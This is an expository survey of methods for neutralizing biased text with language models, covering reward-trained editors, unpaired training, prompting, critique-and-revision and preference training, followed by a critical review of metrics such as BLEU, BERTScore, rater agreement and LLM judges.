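LLMs can also add gender when nobody asks them to. In April 2025, Kotek and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite 640 short texts, once in a journalistic style and once to be funnier. When a text used "he" or "she", the models got the person's gender wrong less than 5% of the time. When a text used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one, such as "she" for a nurse or "he" for a doctor.

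Given a text that called a Mrs. Thompson "they", GPT-4o used "she" in its own narration but kept "they" in a quotation from a colleague. In another text, Gemini turned "Mr. Jackson next door. They seem fine" into a remark about "the Jacksons" because it treated the singular "they" as plural. A tool that rewrites a whole passage to fix its tone could therefore introduce a gender assumption that wasn't in the source.

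## Rewriting whole sentences with large language models

Rewriting a whole passage is riskier than changing one word, but most biased sentences need more than one change. Human editors changed more than one word in about 69% of the pairs in the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. Longer edits are also harder to learn from, because human editors often fix only part of the problem. In a Wikipedia sentence that called a *Star Wars* film "a slight improvement upon the feeble The Phantom Menace", the editor removed "slight" but left "feeble".

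In *Reinforced Sequence Training based Subjective Bias Correction*, Madanagopal and Caverlee (2023) found that more than 15% of sentences that originally had several biased phrases were still biased after human correction. A system trained to reproduce these edits will also learn to leave biased words such as "feeble" in place. They therefore trained their editor to score well on neutrality, fluency and preserving the original meaning.

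### Training on a score instead of a reference edit

The neutrality score comes from a detector that the same researchers had built a year earlier. A BERT classifier trained only on Wikipedia's corrections was right 73% of the time, and they suspected that those corrections covered too few kinds of bias. In *Improving Linguistic Bias Detection in Wikipedia using Cross-Domain Adaptive Pre-Training*, Madanagopal and Caverlee (2022) added labeled sentences from news articles and political books. They also continued the general language training of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on about 600,000 articles close to the target subject, a technique called domain-adaptive pre-training.

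Its F1 score rose from 77 to 88. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are biased with the share of biased sentences that are flagged. The extra pre-training alone raised the score to 80, and the extra labels alone raised it to 83.

Some of those labels are odd, though. One sentence labeled biased in the news data reports that China criticized a US report on its human rights record. The sentence only describes someone else's opinion, and attributing an opinion to its holder is one of the main ways to neutralize a sentence. An editor trained to score well on this detector could learn to avoid reported opinions altogether.

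The 2023 system first learns from Wikipedia pairs in the usual way. It then writes complete rewrites and receives a reward for each one, and training makes the high-reward rewrites more likely. For a source sentence $x$ and a rewrite $\hat y$, the reward is

$$R(x,\hat y)=\alpha R_N(\hat y)+\beta R_S(x,\hat y)+\gamma R_F(\hat y)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. $R_N$ is the detector's probability that the rewrite is neutral, $R_S$ measures how similar its meaning is to the source sentence, and $R_F$ comes from a classifier of grammatical English. $R_N$ depends only on the rewrite, so a system could raise it by deleting the biased half of a sentence. The similarity term is there to prevent that.

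Madanagopal and Caverlee applied the method to an LSTM editor and to BART. Ten people rated bias on a scale from −2 to 2, where a negative score means the rewrite is less biased than the source sentence.

| Editor | Neutrality by the detector | BERTScore | Bias rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, trained on pairs | 45.1 | 86.1 | −0.217 |
| LSTM, after reward training | 63.7 | 93.0 | −0.475 |
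| BART, trained on pairs | 52.5 | 83.2 | −0.418 |
| BART, after reward training | 66.5 | 94.7 | −0.492 |

The neutrality column is weak evidence because the 2022 detector supplies both the reward and the test score. BART gained 14 points on the detector's score but only 0.07 in human ratings, which span a range of four points. The LSTM's gain is more convincing because human raters also noticed it.

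I'd also ignore the paper's comparison with older methods.

Its neutrality scores for word deletion and for the 2019 neutralizing system, 38.19 and 45.80, are identical to the exact-match percentages that Pryzant and colleagues published for deletion and MODULAR. Exact match is a different measure, so these two scores probably don't belong in the same column as the others.

The similarity and fluency rewards seemed to help. With the neutrality reward alone, BART reached the same neutrality score but a BERTScore of only 82. The system also did better than an ordinary transformer on sentences with several problems. On 331 such sentences, a separate tagger still found a biased phrase in 18% of BART's rewrites and 16% of the LSTM's, compared with 42% of the transformer's.

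But a high similarity score doesn't guarantee the same meaning. One source sentence described a group as promoting "the false perception that evolution is a theory in crisis". The human editor changed "the false perception" to "their minority perception". In BART's version, the group promotes the perception that evolution is in crisis "among minorities".

### Training without pairs

Few kinds of text have an archive of corrections like Wikipedia's. Madanagopal and Caverlee (2023), in *Bias Neutralization in Non-Parallel Texts*, therefore built FairBalance, which learns from 201,175 biased and 296,504 neutral sentences that don't correspond to each other. It trains two editors together. $G$ makes biased sentences neutral, and $F$ makes neutral sentences biased. In simplified form, the loss is

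$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}}+5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ident}}$$

- **Adversarial loss**, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, rises when the 2022 detector still finds bias in $G$'s output, or finds none in $F$'s.
- **Cycle loss**, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}}$, measures the difference between $F(G(x))$ and $x$. If $G$ drops a name or a date, $F$ can't restore it, and the loss rises.
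- **Identity loss**, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ident}}$, measures how much $G$ changes a sentence that was already neutral.

A tagger also marks the biased words before $G$ processes the sentence. Adding these marks raised BLEU against 100 human-written neutral versions from 40 to 51 and improved the bias rating from human raters from −0.65 to −0.89.

The cycle loss penalizes $G$ for removing a biased word completely, because $F$ then has no information from which to recover it. FairBalance made a good edit when it turned "Unfortunately, Terry Fox could not finish his courageous run" into "Terry fox couldn't finish his run", but the loss penalizes the removal of "courageous". This may be why some bias survives in other rewrites. For example, a "respected" singer-songwriter became one "regarded as a leading" singer-songwriter.

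The human ratings don't show whether FairBalance preserves meaning. Raters used a scale on which 4 meant very similar content, yet Madanagopal and Caverlee describe the lowest average, 1.39, as the best, so either the scale or the conclusion is reversed.

Small editors like BART are still used, for example in the 2026 news tool by Ghosh and colleagues. An LLM can do the same job without special training, although researchers have found several ways to improve on a simple prompt.

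### A plain instruction

Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing the Narrative*, tested how much the wording of the instruction matters. They collected more than 30,000 crime articles published between 2013 and 2023 by CNN, Fox News, Newsweek, The Daily Beast and The Washington Times. GPT-4o Mini, a small LLM from 2024, scored each paragraph for racial or religious bias as 0 (none), 1 (moderate) or 2 (extreme). It then rewrote paragraphs that had scored 1 or 2, using three prompts of increasing strength:

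1. **The writer's wording.** Remove racial bias and emotional language that reinforces stereotypes, and keep every fact.
2. **Quotations too.** Also paraphrase biased quotations and headlines instead of repeating them.
3. **Abstraction too.** Also avoid any reference to race, ethnicity or religion when describing negative actions, and describe highly charged events in general terms.

Five people rated each rewrite, and GPT-4o Mini rated its own rewrites. The first four rows show the share of paragraphs with no bias left.

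| Measure | Wording | Quotations too | Abstraction too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate bias removed, by people | 55.2% | 55.4% | 56.4% |
| Extreme bias removed, by people | 32.1% | 44.2% | 44.8% |
| Moderate bias removed, by GPT-4o Mini | 84.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Extreme bias removed, by GPT-4o Mini | 74.4% | 72.0% | 86.4% |
| Similarity to the original, by people (−2 to 2) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
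| Similarity computed from sentence vectors (−1 to 1) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Human raters found that rewriting quotations reduced extreme bias by 12 points but made no difference to moderate bias, presumably because much of the most extreme language was in quotations. They found almost no further improvement when the abstraction rules were added. GPT-4o Mini's ratings showed a 14-point improvement from those rules, which is one reason to be wary of a model's evaluation of its own rewrites.

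The abstraction prompt also contradicts itself. It requires the model to keep all factual information, but its own example replaces a statement that someone used racial slurs against a particular group with "The individual made inappropriate comments". In a report on a hate crime, this edit would remove the reason for the story. Kuo and colleagues had in mind readers who want to avoid all biased language, even in quotations. The edit may be reasonable for those readers, but a newsroom couldn't publish it.

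*The "10th Juror"* (October 2026) uses a much more cautious prompt for Dutch government policy texts. The prompt requires the smallest possible edits and forbids new facts, actors, numbers or causal claims. The model must return one formal sentence with a note of its main changes. But the prompt allows an exception to its rule on preserving facts when "the factual wording itself is the biased framing". The model must decide when that applies, which is the hardest part of the task.

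Tests from May 2026 suggest that telling an LLM what counts as a violation helps it greatly. *Beyond Similarity* converted Wikipedia's NPOV policy into short rules, each with a condition and an action, and had an LLM check which conditions a sentence met. For a sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization", a search for policy text on a similar topic finds advice about describing political movements, but the relevant rule is about stating disputed descriptions in Wikipedia's own voice.

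| Guidance in the prompt | DeepSeek-V4: violations fixed | DeepSeek-V4: preservation (1–5) | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters: violations fixed | Qwen3: preservation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy rules | 32.7% | 4.70 | 6.5% | 4.94 |
| Policy passages on similar topics (best result) | 60.8% | 4.44 | 58.9% | 3.79 |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 4.24 | 62.6% | 3.99 |
| Only the rules that apply | 68.2% | 4.13 | 64.5% | 3.70 |

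Without rules, Qwen3 fixed almost nothing and probably returned most sentences nearly unchanged. With rules, it came within four points of DeepSeek-V4. Giving DeepSeek-V4 only the applicable rules instead of all of them improved the result by only about five sentences out of 107, so most of the benefit came from having the policy in the prompt. Preservation fell as more violations were fixed. An LLM judge produced these scores, but two people who checked 40 cases ranked the main methods in the same order.

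### Critique, then revision

A single prompt gives the model one attempt. In critique and revision, a judge looks at the attempt and explains what is wrong with it, and the model tries again. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, applies this to each word as an LLM writes new text:

1. The LLM proposes a word, and a second model, the judge, scores it from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency.
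2. If the fairness score is too low, the judge writes a specific criticism, such as that the word reinforces the stereotype that surgeons must be male.
3. The LLM proposes another word in response.
4. The judge scores the new word, and the program keeps it if its combined score is the best so far.

The loop stops when a word passes or after a set number of rounds. Two rounds of revision take three calls to the LLM and five to the judge, so the method is much slower than giving the LLM a plain instruction.

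Raheem tested it on 200 fill-in-the-blank prompts in English and Urdu. Critique and revision raised the average fairness score by up to 0.40, more than the two alternatives tested. However, some improvement is built in, because the program keeps a revision only when the judge scores it higher, and the same judge gives the final scores.

One alternative has the LLM check its own word against eight written principles instead of using an outside judge. The idea comes from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes its own answers against a list of principles. This worked less well for weaker models. A related problem appeared when Raheem had each LLM decide which words needed checking during longer passages. GPT-4o Mini flagged 13% of words, while Gemma 3, a smaller model, flagged 95% and so would try to rewrite nearly everything.

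To neutralize existing text, the loop's judge would also have to score how faithful each revision is to the source. Raheem's judge checks fairness and fluency, which is enough for new text because there is no source sentence to preserve. A revision of existing text could pass both checks and still drop a fact.

### A list of biased phrases with replacements

UnBias-Plus, a toolkit by Radwan and colleagues, shows each change it proposes. Here is how it would process an invented sentence, "The senator's reckless scheme would gut protections for thousands of workers." The fields come from the toolkit, but the entries are only illustrative.

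| Field | First phrase | Second phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Original phrase | reckless scheme | gut |
| Position in the text | characters 14–29 | characters 36–39 |
| Bias type | loaded language | loaded language |
| Severity | high | medium |
| Reason | condemns the plan and implies dishonesty | dramatizes the effect of the plan |
| Replacement | proposal | reduce |

The full rewrite would be "The senator's proposal would reduce protections for thousands of workers." A separate program locates each phrase so the web page can highlight it.

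A journalist could accept "proposal" and reject "reduce". If the plan would abolish most of the protections, "reduce" understates it, and "remove most" would be better. The model can't infer this from the sentence, but the list shows the journalist which words to check.

Radwan and colleagues tested two versions on 175 biased and 175 unbiased news sentences from a dataset they had not used for training. They used GPT-4o Mini to judge most of the results.

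| Measure | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias reduction | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| Biased words covered | 85% | 71% |
| Quality of individual replacements (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.58 |
| Quality of the full rewrite (1–5) | 3.15 | 3.08 |
| Recognizes unbiased text (1–5): mean, median | 3.44, 2 | 4.16, 5 |
| Avoids needless edits (1–5): mean, median | 3.97, 3 | 4.44, 5 |
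| Fabricated content | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The three-point difference in bias reduction could easily be due to chance with so few sentences. The trade-off lower in the table is clearer. The smaller model finds more of the biased words but also changes more unbiased text.

The smaller model's scores for the unbiased sentences had a median of 2, so at least half were 2 or lower, and the mean could be no higher than about 3.5. The actual mean was 3.44, so nearly all the scores must have been either 2 or 5. The smaller model therefore seems to have misjudged about half of the unbiased sentences. If the larger model's scores were split in the same way, it misjudged a little over a quarter.

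The better model depends on how it is used. An editor checking a single article can dismiss false alarms, so they may prefer the smaller model for its wider coverage. A program that rewrites thousands of articles without human review would do less damage with the larger model.

### Learning from preferred and rejected rewrites

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on good rewrites but gives it no examples of bad ones to avoid. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zan and colleagues, 2025) added bad examples for a competition on rewriting Chinese sentences with gender bias. Each training example has a source sentence, a human edit that the model should prefer, and a deliberately worse rewrite from GPT-4. There are three kinds of worse rewrite, shown here with invented versions of the earlier sentence about programmers. The preferred rewrite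 would be "Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity."

- **Bias kept, meaning distorted:** "A lead programmer usually spends his career in the spotlight."
- **Bias removed, meaning distorted:** "Lead programmers often spend their careers in the spotlight."
- **Bias kept, meaning preserved:** "A lead programmer typically spends his career in obscurity."

The second kind of rejected example trains the model to do more than remove "his", and the third trains it to do more than paraphrase faithfully. None of the three kinds is a rewrite that fixes the bias and keeps the meaning but makes unnecessary changes, so the rejected examples do little to discourage such changes directly.

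The training method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It tracks how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each rewrite $y$ of a source sentence $x$, using the ratio

$$r(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the rewrite and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen reference model. For a preferred rewrite $y_w$ and a rejected rewrite $y_l$, the loss is

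$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w)-\log r(y_l)]\big)$$

averaged over the training examples. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

If the two models start out identical, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred rewrite twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. With $\beta$ set to 1 for simplicity, $\sigma(\log 4)$ is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

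| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, prompt only | 0.218 |
| The same model, trained on preferences from another project | 0.223 |
| The same model, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.259 |
| The same Qwen2.5 model, trained on Cheng and colleagues' preferences | 0.286 |

The preference-trained model outperformed the much stronger GPT-4o and came first in the competition. Preferences from another project helped very little, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to a poor match with the task. But BLEU is the only measure they report for rewriting, and it can give a high score to a rewrite that keeps the bias and a low score to a good rewrite in different words. The result shows that the model learned to write more like the human editors, but it is only indirect evidence that the rewrites were less biased.

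### Control, data and review

The four methods differ most in what someone has to prepare beforehand and what a reviewer sees afterward.

| Method | How to change its behavior | Data needed | What a reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Edit the prompt | None, though written rules help | A rewrite, sometimes with a short note |
| Critique and revision | Edit the judge's criteria or the number of rounds | None for training | A rewrite, plus the criticisms if the program saves them |
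| Phrase list (UnBias-Plus) | Choose a model, accept or reject each edit, or retrain | Text with biased phrases labeled and explained | Each phrase with a reason and a replacement, plus a full rewrite |
| Preference training | Change the examples and retrain | Human edits, each with a worse rewrite | Only a rewrite, unless the prompt asks for more |

A plain instruction is the easiest to adjust, since a newspaper that wants its quotations left alone can add a sentence to the prompt. But the model may not follow it. GPT-3.5 Turbo made unrelated changes despite an instruction not to, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found that GPT-4 changed much more than Wikipedia's editors did. Preference training could discourage needless edits more consistently if its rejected examples included them, but changing the policy later would require new examples and retraining.

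Preference training needs relatively little data. Cheng and colleagues had 3,672 training sentences for rewriting, and GPT-4 could generate the rejected versions cheaply. The human edits are the main expense, and any bias the editors missed becomes part of what the model learns to prefer.

The phrase list makes review easier, because a person can judge "gut" and "reduce" side by side without rereading the whole article. But the model writes the full rewrite as a separate field, so the list may omit some changes. A standard text-comparison program would catch these by marking every difference from the source sentence, and it would work equally well with the other three methods.

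## Measuring bias reduction and meaning preservation

Marking every difference between a text and its rewrite shows what an editor changed, but not whether the rewrite is less biased or keeps the original meaning. Researchers usually score these two qualities separately, and a bad rewrite can score high on most of their measures.

### Comparing a rewrite with the reference edit

In an invented example, a human editor revises the sentence "Unfortunately, the council approved the controversial plan after a lengthy debate" by deleting only "unfortunately". Ashkinaze and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which the human editor deleted only that word and GPT-4 made many other changes. The table shows scores for four possible rewrites of the invented sentence, using the human edit as the reference and ignoring capitals and punctuation.

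| Rewrite | Exact match | BLEU | Edit precision | Edit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence unchanged | No | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes "unfortunately", "controversial" and "lengthy" | No | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Deletes "unfortunately" and changes "approved" to "rejected" | No | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Deletes only "unfortunately" | Yes | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

A system can't raise its exact-match score by copying its input, but a good rewrite gets no credit if its wording differs from the reference. The first three rewrites also count equally as failures, although only one of them reverses the council's decision.

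BLEU gives partial credit for shared word sequences:

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\left(1,\;e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the rewrite's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference edit, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths in words of the rewrite and the reference edit. The first factor lowers the score of a rewrite that is shorter than the reference edit. The unchanged sentence shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference edit, 9 of its 10 word pairs, 8 of its 9 triples and 7 of its 8 four-word sequences, which gives a score of 0.89. Dropping the two adjectives breaks up most of the longer sequences and shortens the sentence, so the score falls to 0.40, a much larger drop than reversing the vote causes.

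The Wikipedia test set has the same problem, because its sentences average about 26 words and the human editor changed only one word in each. The table gives BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100 and the average human ratings that Pryzant and colleagues collected. Lower ratings mean less bias and less change in meaning.

| System | BLEU | Bias | Meaning change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence copied unchanged | 91.33 | – | – |
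| Style transfer by back-translation | 84.95 | −0.390 | 1.126 |
| Transformer built for translation | 86.40 | −0.458 | 0.905 |
| Li and colleagues' delete-and-retrieve method | 88.46 | −0.456 | 1.294 |
| Detector alone, always deleting its top word | 92.43 | −0.324 | 1.108 |
| MODULAR | 93.52 | −0.467 | 0.996 |
| CONCURRENT | 93.94 | −0.423 | 0.758 |
| Human editors | 100 | −0.551 | 1.128 |

Returning the source sentence unchanged scored only 2.6 points below the best system and higher than three of the trained systems in the table. It also beat MODULAR's editor before denoising practice, which scored 90.32. The translation transformer scored lower than the unchanged source too, yet people found that it reduced bias about as much as MODULAR did, with slightly less change in meaning. Its sentences read worse, but that hardly justifies ranking it below a system that changes nothing.

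Comparing the edits instead of the whole sentences takes away the credit for untouched words. If $A$ is the set of words that the system removed and $B$ the set that the human editor removed, then

$$\text{edit precision}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|},\qquad \text{edit recall}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|}$$

In the second rewrite of the council sentence, $A$ contains "unfortunately", "controversial" and "lengthy", and $B$ contains only "unfortunately", so recall is 1 and precision is one third. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave out very common words such as "the" and set precision to 0 when a system removes nothing. For GPT-4, they found an average recall of 0.79 and an average precision of 0.37.

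These two scores cover only the words that a system removes. A rewrite that deletes "unfortunately" and adds "by a narrow margin" would score 1 on both, despite the invented detail. The scores also don't measure the quality of replacements. In one example from Ashkinaze and colleagues, GPT-4 removed the word "noted" from a description of a photographer, as the human editor had, but added a long phrase that was just as biased. The researchers therefore counted added words separately and measured how far each rewrite was from the source sentence.

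All of these measures also depend on the human editor being right. In one source sentence, a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The human editor changed this to "treats", which makes the claim sound more certain, while one of GPT-4's versions had "claims to treat". GPT-4's version is better, but it scores lower in any comparison with the reference edit.

### Similarity without matching words

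BERTScore can recognize that "killed" is close to "murdered". A language model gives each token a vector, and the score matches every token to the most similar token in the other sentence:

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{b}_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{b}_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{a}_i$ represent the $m$ tokens of the source sentence or reference edit, and the vectors $\mathbf{b}_j$ represent the $n$ tokens of the rewrite. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers usually report $F$.

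When there is no reference edit, researchers compare the rewrite with the source sentence, so an unchanged copy gets a perfect score. In *POWERTRANSFORMER*, for example, PPLM's BERTScore of 0.95 was almost equal to PowerTransformer's 0.96, although PPLM rarely reached the target agency. BERTScore isn't meant to measure agency, so the two systems look about equally good on these scores alone.

BERTScore can also miss a serious change in meaning. "Approved" and "rejected" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are probably close, and almost every other word in the two council sentences is the same.

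*Mind the Style Gap* (2025) tested similarity scores on 500 specially built samples that combined content errors with large style changes. Many of the scores had no correlation with human judgments of content on these samples unless they took the intended style change into account. A plain similarity score falls in the same way whether an editor makes the requested change or loses a fact.

A simpler method gives each whole sentence one vector and accepts the rewrite if the cosine is above a cut-off. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, used such a cut-off to check an LLM's judgments of meaning. Their main product was ParaDeHate, a set of 8,276 hateful posts with non-hateful rewrites. GPT-4o mini did all three steps:

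1. It rewrote the post without the hateful language.
2. It answered yes or no to whether the rewrite kept the meaning.
3. It answered yes or no to whether the rewrite was still toxic.

Yuan and colleagues kept only the pairs that passed both checks. They had first tried the process on an existing collection of toxic comments, where they compared the LLM's answers about meaning with a cosine cut-off of 0.70. They chose that cut-off after looking at a sample of pairs. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa:

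$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 90% of pairs but would agree on 78% by chance, kappa is 0.55. That is the value Yuan and colleagues found for meaning. For toxicity, the LLM's agreement with a separate classifier was higher, at 0.72.

A kappa of 0.55 indicates moderate agreement, but because both checks were automated, it can't show which was right when they disagreed. GPT-4o mini was also judging its own rewrites. The cut-off is another problem because it passes a pair at 0.71 and fails one at 0.69, though no reader could tell the difference.

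Yuan and colleagues then compared rewriting methods on ParaDeHate, using a different model to compute similarity.

| Method | Rated non-toxic | Similarity to source | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source copied unchanged | 31% | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Toxic words deleted | 65% | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Li and colleagues' method, template version | 95% | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| BART, trained on ParaDeHate | 95% | 0.78 | 0.31 |

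Copying the input unchanged gets the best possible similarity score. The template method matches BART on toxicity but loses most of the content. BLEU rewards copying much less here than on Wikipedia because the reference rewrites change far more of each post. BLEU is therefore least suitable for evaluating light edits, which neutralizing usually requires.

### Classifiers and word lists

The 31% in the first row comes from the classifier. Every source post came from a collection that people had labeled as hate speech, yet the classifier rated nearly a third of them as non-toxic. A system gets credit for these posts without doing anything. A fairer measure starts from the source sentence's own score:

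$$\text{bias reduction}=1-\frac{b(\text{rewrite})}{b(\text{source})}$$

where $b$ is the classifier's estimate that a sentence is biased. The news tool by Ghosh and colleagues, for example, gets a probability for each sentence from a classifier trained on labeled news text. A fall from 0.80 to 0.20 would be a reduction of 75%.

This formula gives no credit for copying, but it doesn't penalize deletion. An edit that cuts a sentence down to "The council met" would probably get an excellent score. The result also depends on how readily the classifier labels a sentence as biased. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' 2024 tests, half of the sentences were biased, but GPT-3.5 labeled 83% of them as biased when given no examples. Another model, Mistral-Medium, labeled too many as neutral.

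Some of these errors would also reward the wrong edits. The LLMs flagged as biased a sentence that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite". An editor could lower the sentence's bias score by removing the insult, but the article would then no longer report what the advertisement said.

Counting words from a lexicon is easier to inspect, because anyone can see which words produced the score. But like PowerTransformer's agency score, it relies on labels that ignore context, and it gives an advantage to editors guided by the same lexicon.

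### Measuring each kind of change separately

A single similarity score can't show whether an editor replaced one word or merged three sentences. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) therefore sorts 57 measures mostly into four levels of language, with four more that count the parts of an argument. The paper covers how LLMs improve arguments, not how they remove bias, but the levels also suit neutralizing. The last column of the table suggests what to look for.

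| Level | Measures | What they cover | Warning sign in a neutralizing edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 14 | Word length, vocabulary, readability, characters changed | Many new words when only one was biased |
| Syntactic | 15 | Clause types, and sentences copied, split, merged, deleted or added | Any merged, deleted or added sentence |
| Semantic | 22 | Sentiment, overall text quality, rhetorical structure | Praise turned into criticism, or the reverse |
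| Pragmatic | 2 | Persuasiveness and coherence, rated by an LLM | A rewrite that argues its case more strongly |

The syntactic level is probably the most useful addition. A program aligns the sentences of the two texts, so a source sentence with no counterpart is a deletion, and two source sentences with the same counterpart are a merger. In the longer essays, Llama 3.1, the largest LLM tested, made mergers more often than any other change. Merging may help an essay, but it would make a neutrality edit much harder to check.

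None of the semantic measures that Huber and Niklaus describe checks facts, so the researchers learned only by reading a sample that Llama 3.1 had invented references in some essays that already cited sources. Percentages can also mislead, because a tiny change is a huge percentage when the original score is close to zero. This is why the average change in sentiment was 629%, while the median was −15%.

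### How far people agree

Researchers usually check automatic scores against human ratings, but people often disagree as well. Pryzant and colleagues gave their crowdworkers a five-question test on recognizing bias, which about half of 30,000 passed. They then measured how well the raters agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were random. Alpha was 0.65 for fluency, 0.51 for bias and 0.33 for meaning. In other words, raters disagreed about meaning two-thirds as much as they would have by chance.

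The raters in *POWERTRANSFORMER* agreed 75% of the time when choosing between two rewrites. Random choices would agree about half the time, so alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52.

Newer studies report better agreement on meaning. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), five raters reached an agreement of 0.608 on whether rewritten dialogue kept its meaning. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, had three people rate each rewrite in ten languages, and their average alpha for factual accuracy was 0.79. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ. Jangra and de Wynter's raters judged whether the rewrite contained content missing from its input, which is a narrower question than how different two sentences are in meaning and probably easier to agree on.

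Pryzant and colleagues also tested how well two automatic scores matched their human ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Automatic score | Fluency | Bias | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Exact match | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Neither score gives much information about meaning. The paper labels these figures both as Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, and as $R^2$, the square of a correlation. If they are squares, the correlation between BLEU and meaning is 0.40, still too weak to rely on. Some of the weakness must also come from the ratings, which vary too much between raters for any score to match them closely.

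The ratings for meaning change are hard to interpret even when raters agree, because a lower score is not always better. Some change in meaning is the purpose of the edit. A careful rater should count the change from "exposed" to "described" as a difference, whereas an unchanged copy would score 0. CONCURRENT scored lower than the human editors it learned from, but that does not necessarily mean it preserves meaning better.

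A low score therefore shows only that the editor changed little, unless it is read alongside the bias rating. The program that always deleted one word scored 1.108, changing the meaning almost as much as the human editors did, but it reduced bias much less, so more of its damage to the meaning was presumably unnecessary.

Ratings also depend on what else people see. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 147 people whether edits added information beyond what neutrality required. Participants said the human editors' versions did so 23% of the time when shown beside GPT-4's ordinary rewrites, and 33% of the time when shown beside its longer rewrites from a critique-and-revision prompt. They also judged GPT-4's version more neutral than the human editor's in about 70% of comparisons, so readers don't necessarily prefer the human edit used as the reference.

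### LLMs as judges

Many recent studies replace human raters with an LLM. The LLM judge in *Beyond Similarity* receives the source sentence, the rewrite and a Wikipedia editor's description of the problem. It decides whether the rewrite fully fixes that problem, then rates the quality of the fix, preservation of facts, tone and fluency, each from 1 to 5. Its instructions rule out fixing the problem by dropping essential facts.

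Before rewrites go to the judge, a program compares each one with its source sentence character by character and fails any that is more than 98% identical. This prevents credit for copying, but it could also fail a good edit, such as deleting "only" from a 300-character sentence.

Averaging the marks can hide a large difference in bias reduction. Qwen3 fixed about ten times as many violations with the applicable rules as without any, but its average over the four marks rose only from 3.58 to 3.71. Even without rules, it lost almost no marks for preservation and scored a perfect 5.00 for fluency.

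The two people who checked 40 of the cases did not know which method had produced each rewrite.

| Guidance given to the editor | Fixed, by the LLM judge | Fixed, by people |
|---|---|---|
| Policy passages on similar topics | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| Only the rules that apply | 70.0% | 92.4% |

The LLM judge was much stricter than the people. It ranked the three methods in the same order as they did, but this only modestly supports its rankings, since three methods can be ordered in just six ways. The gap of 18 to 30 points is a stronger reason not to treat an LLM's fix rate as the rate people would find.

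An LLM judge can also measure something that similarity scores tend to miss. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define the change in certainty between a source text $x_o$ and its rewrite $x_M$ as

$$\delta(x_o,x_M)=c(x_M)-c(x_o)$$

where $c$ is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. In practice, they estimate the difference directly. GPT-5.4 mini sees the texts as A and B, without knowing which is the original, and chooses which one states the main finding with more certainty. It then does this again with the order reversed. If both answers point the same way, the milder one counts, and if they conflict, the pair counts as a tie.

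On 240 pairs, the judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical person's answers correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. People agreed poorly here too, with an alpha of about 0.25, so the judge did better than an individual rater on a question with no very firm answer. By this measure, the five LLMs tested changed the certainty of 12.5% to 75.3% of texts, depending on the model and task.

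When an editor neutralizes text, changing how certain a claim sounds can be correct. Replacing "exposed" with "described", for example, should make the claim less certain. But an editor that changes "may cause" to "causes" has added epistemological bias, and its rewrite could easily still get a high BERTScore.

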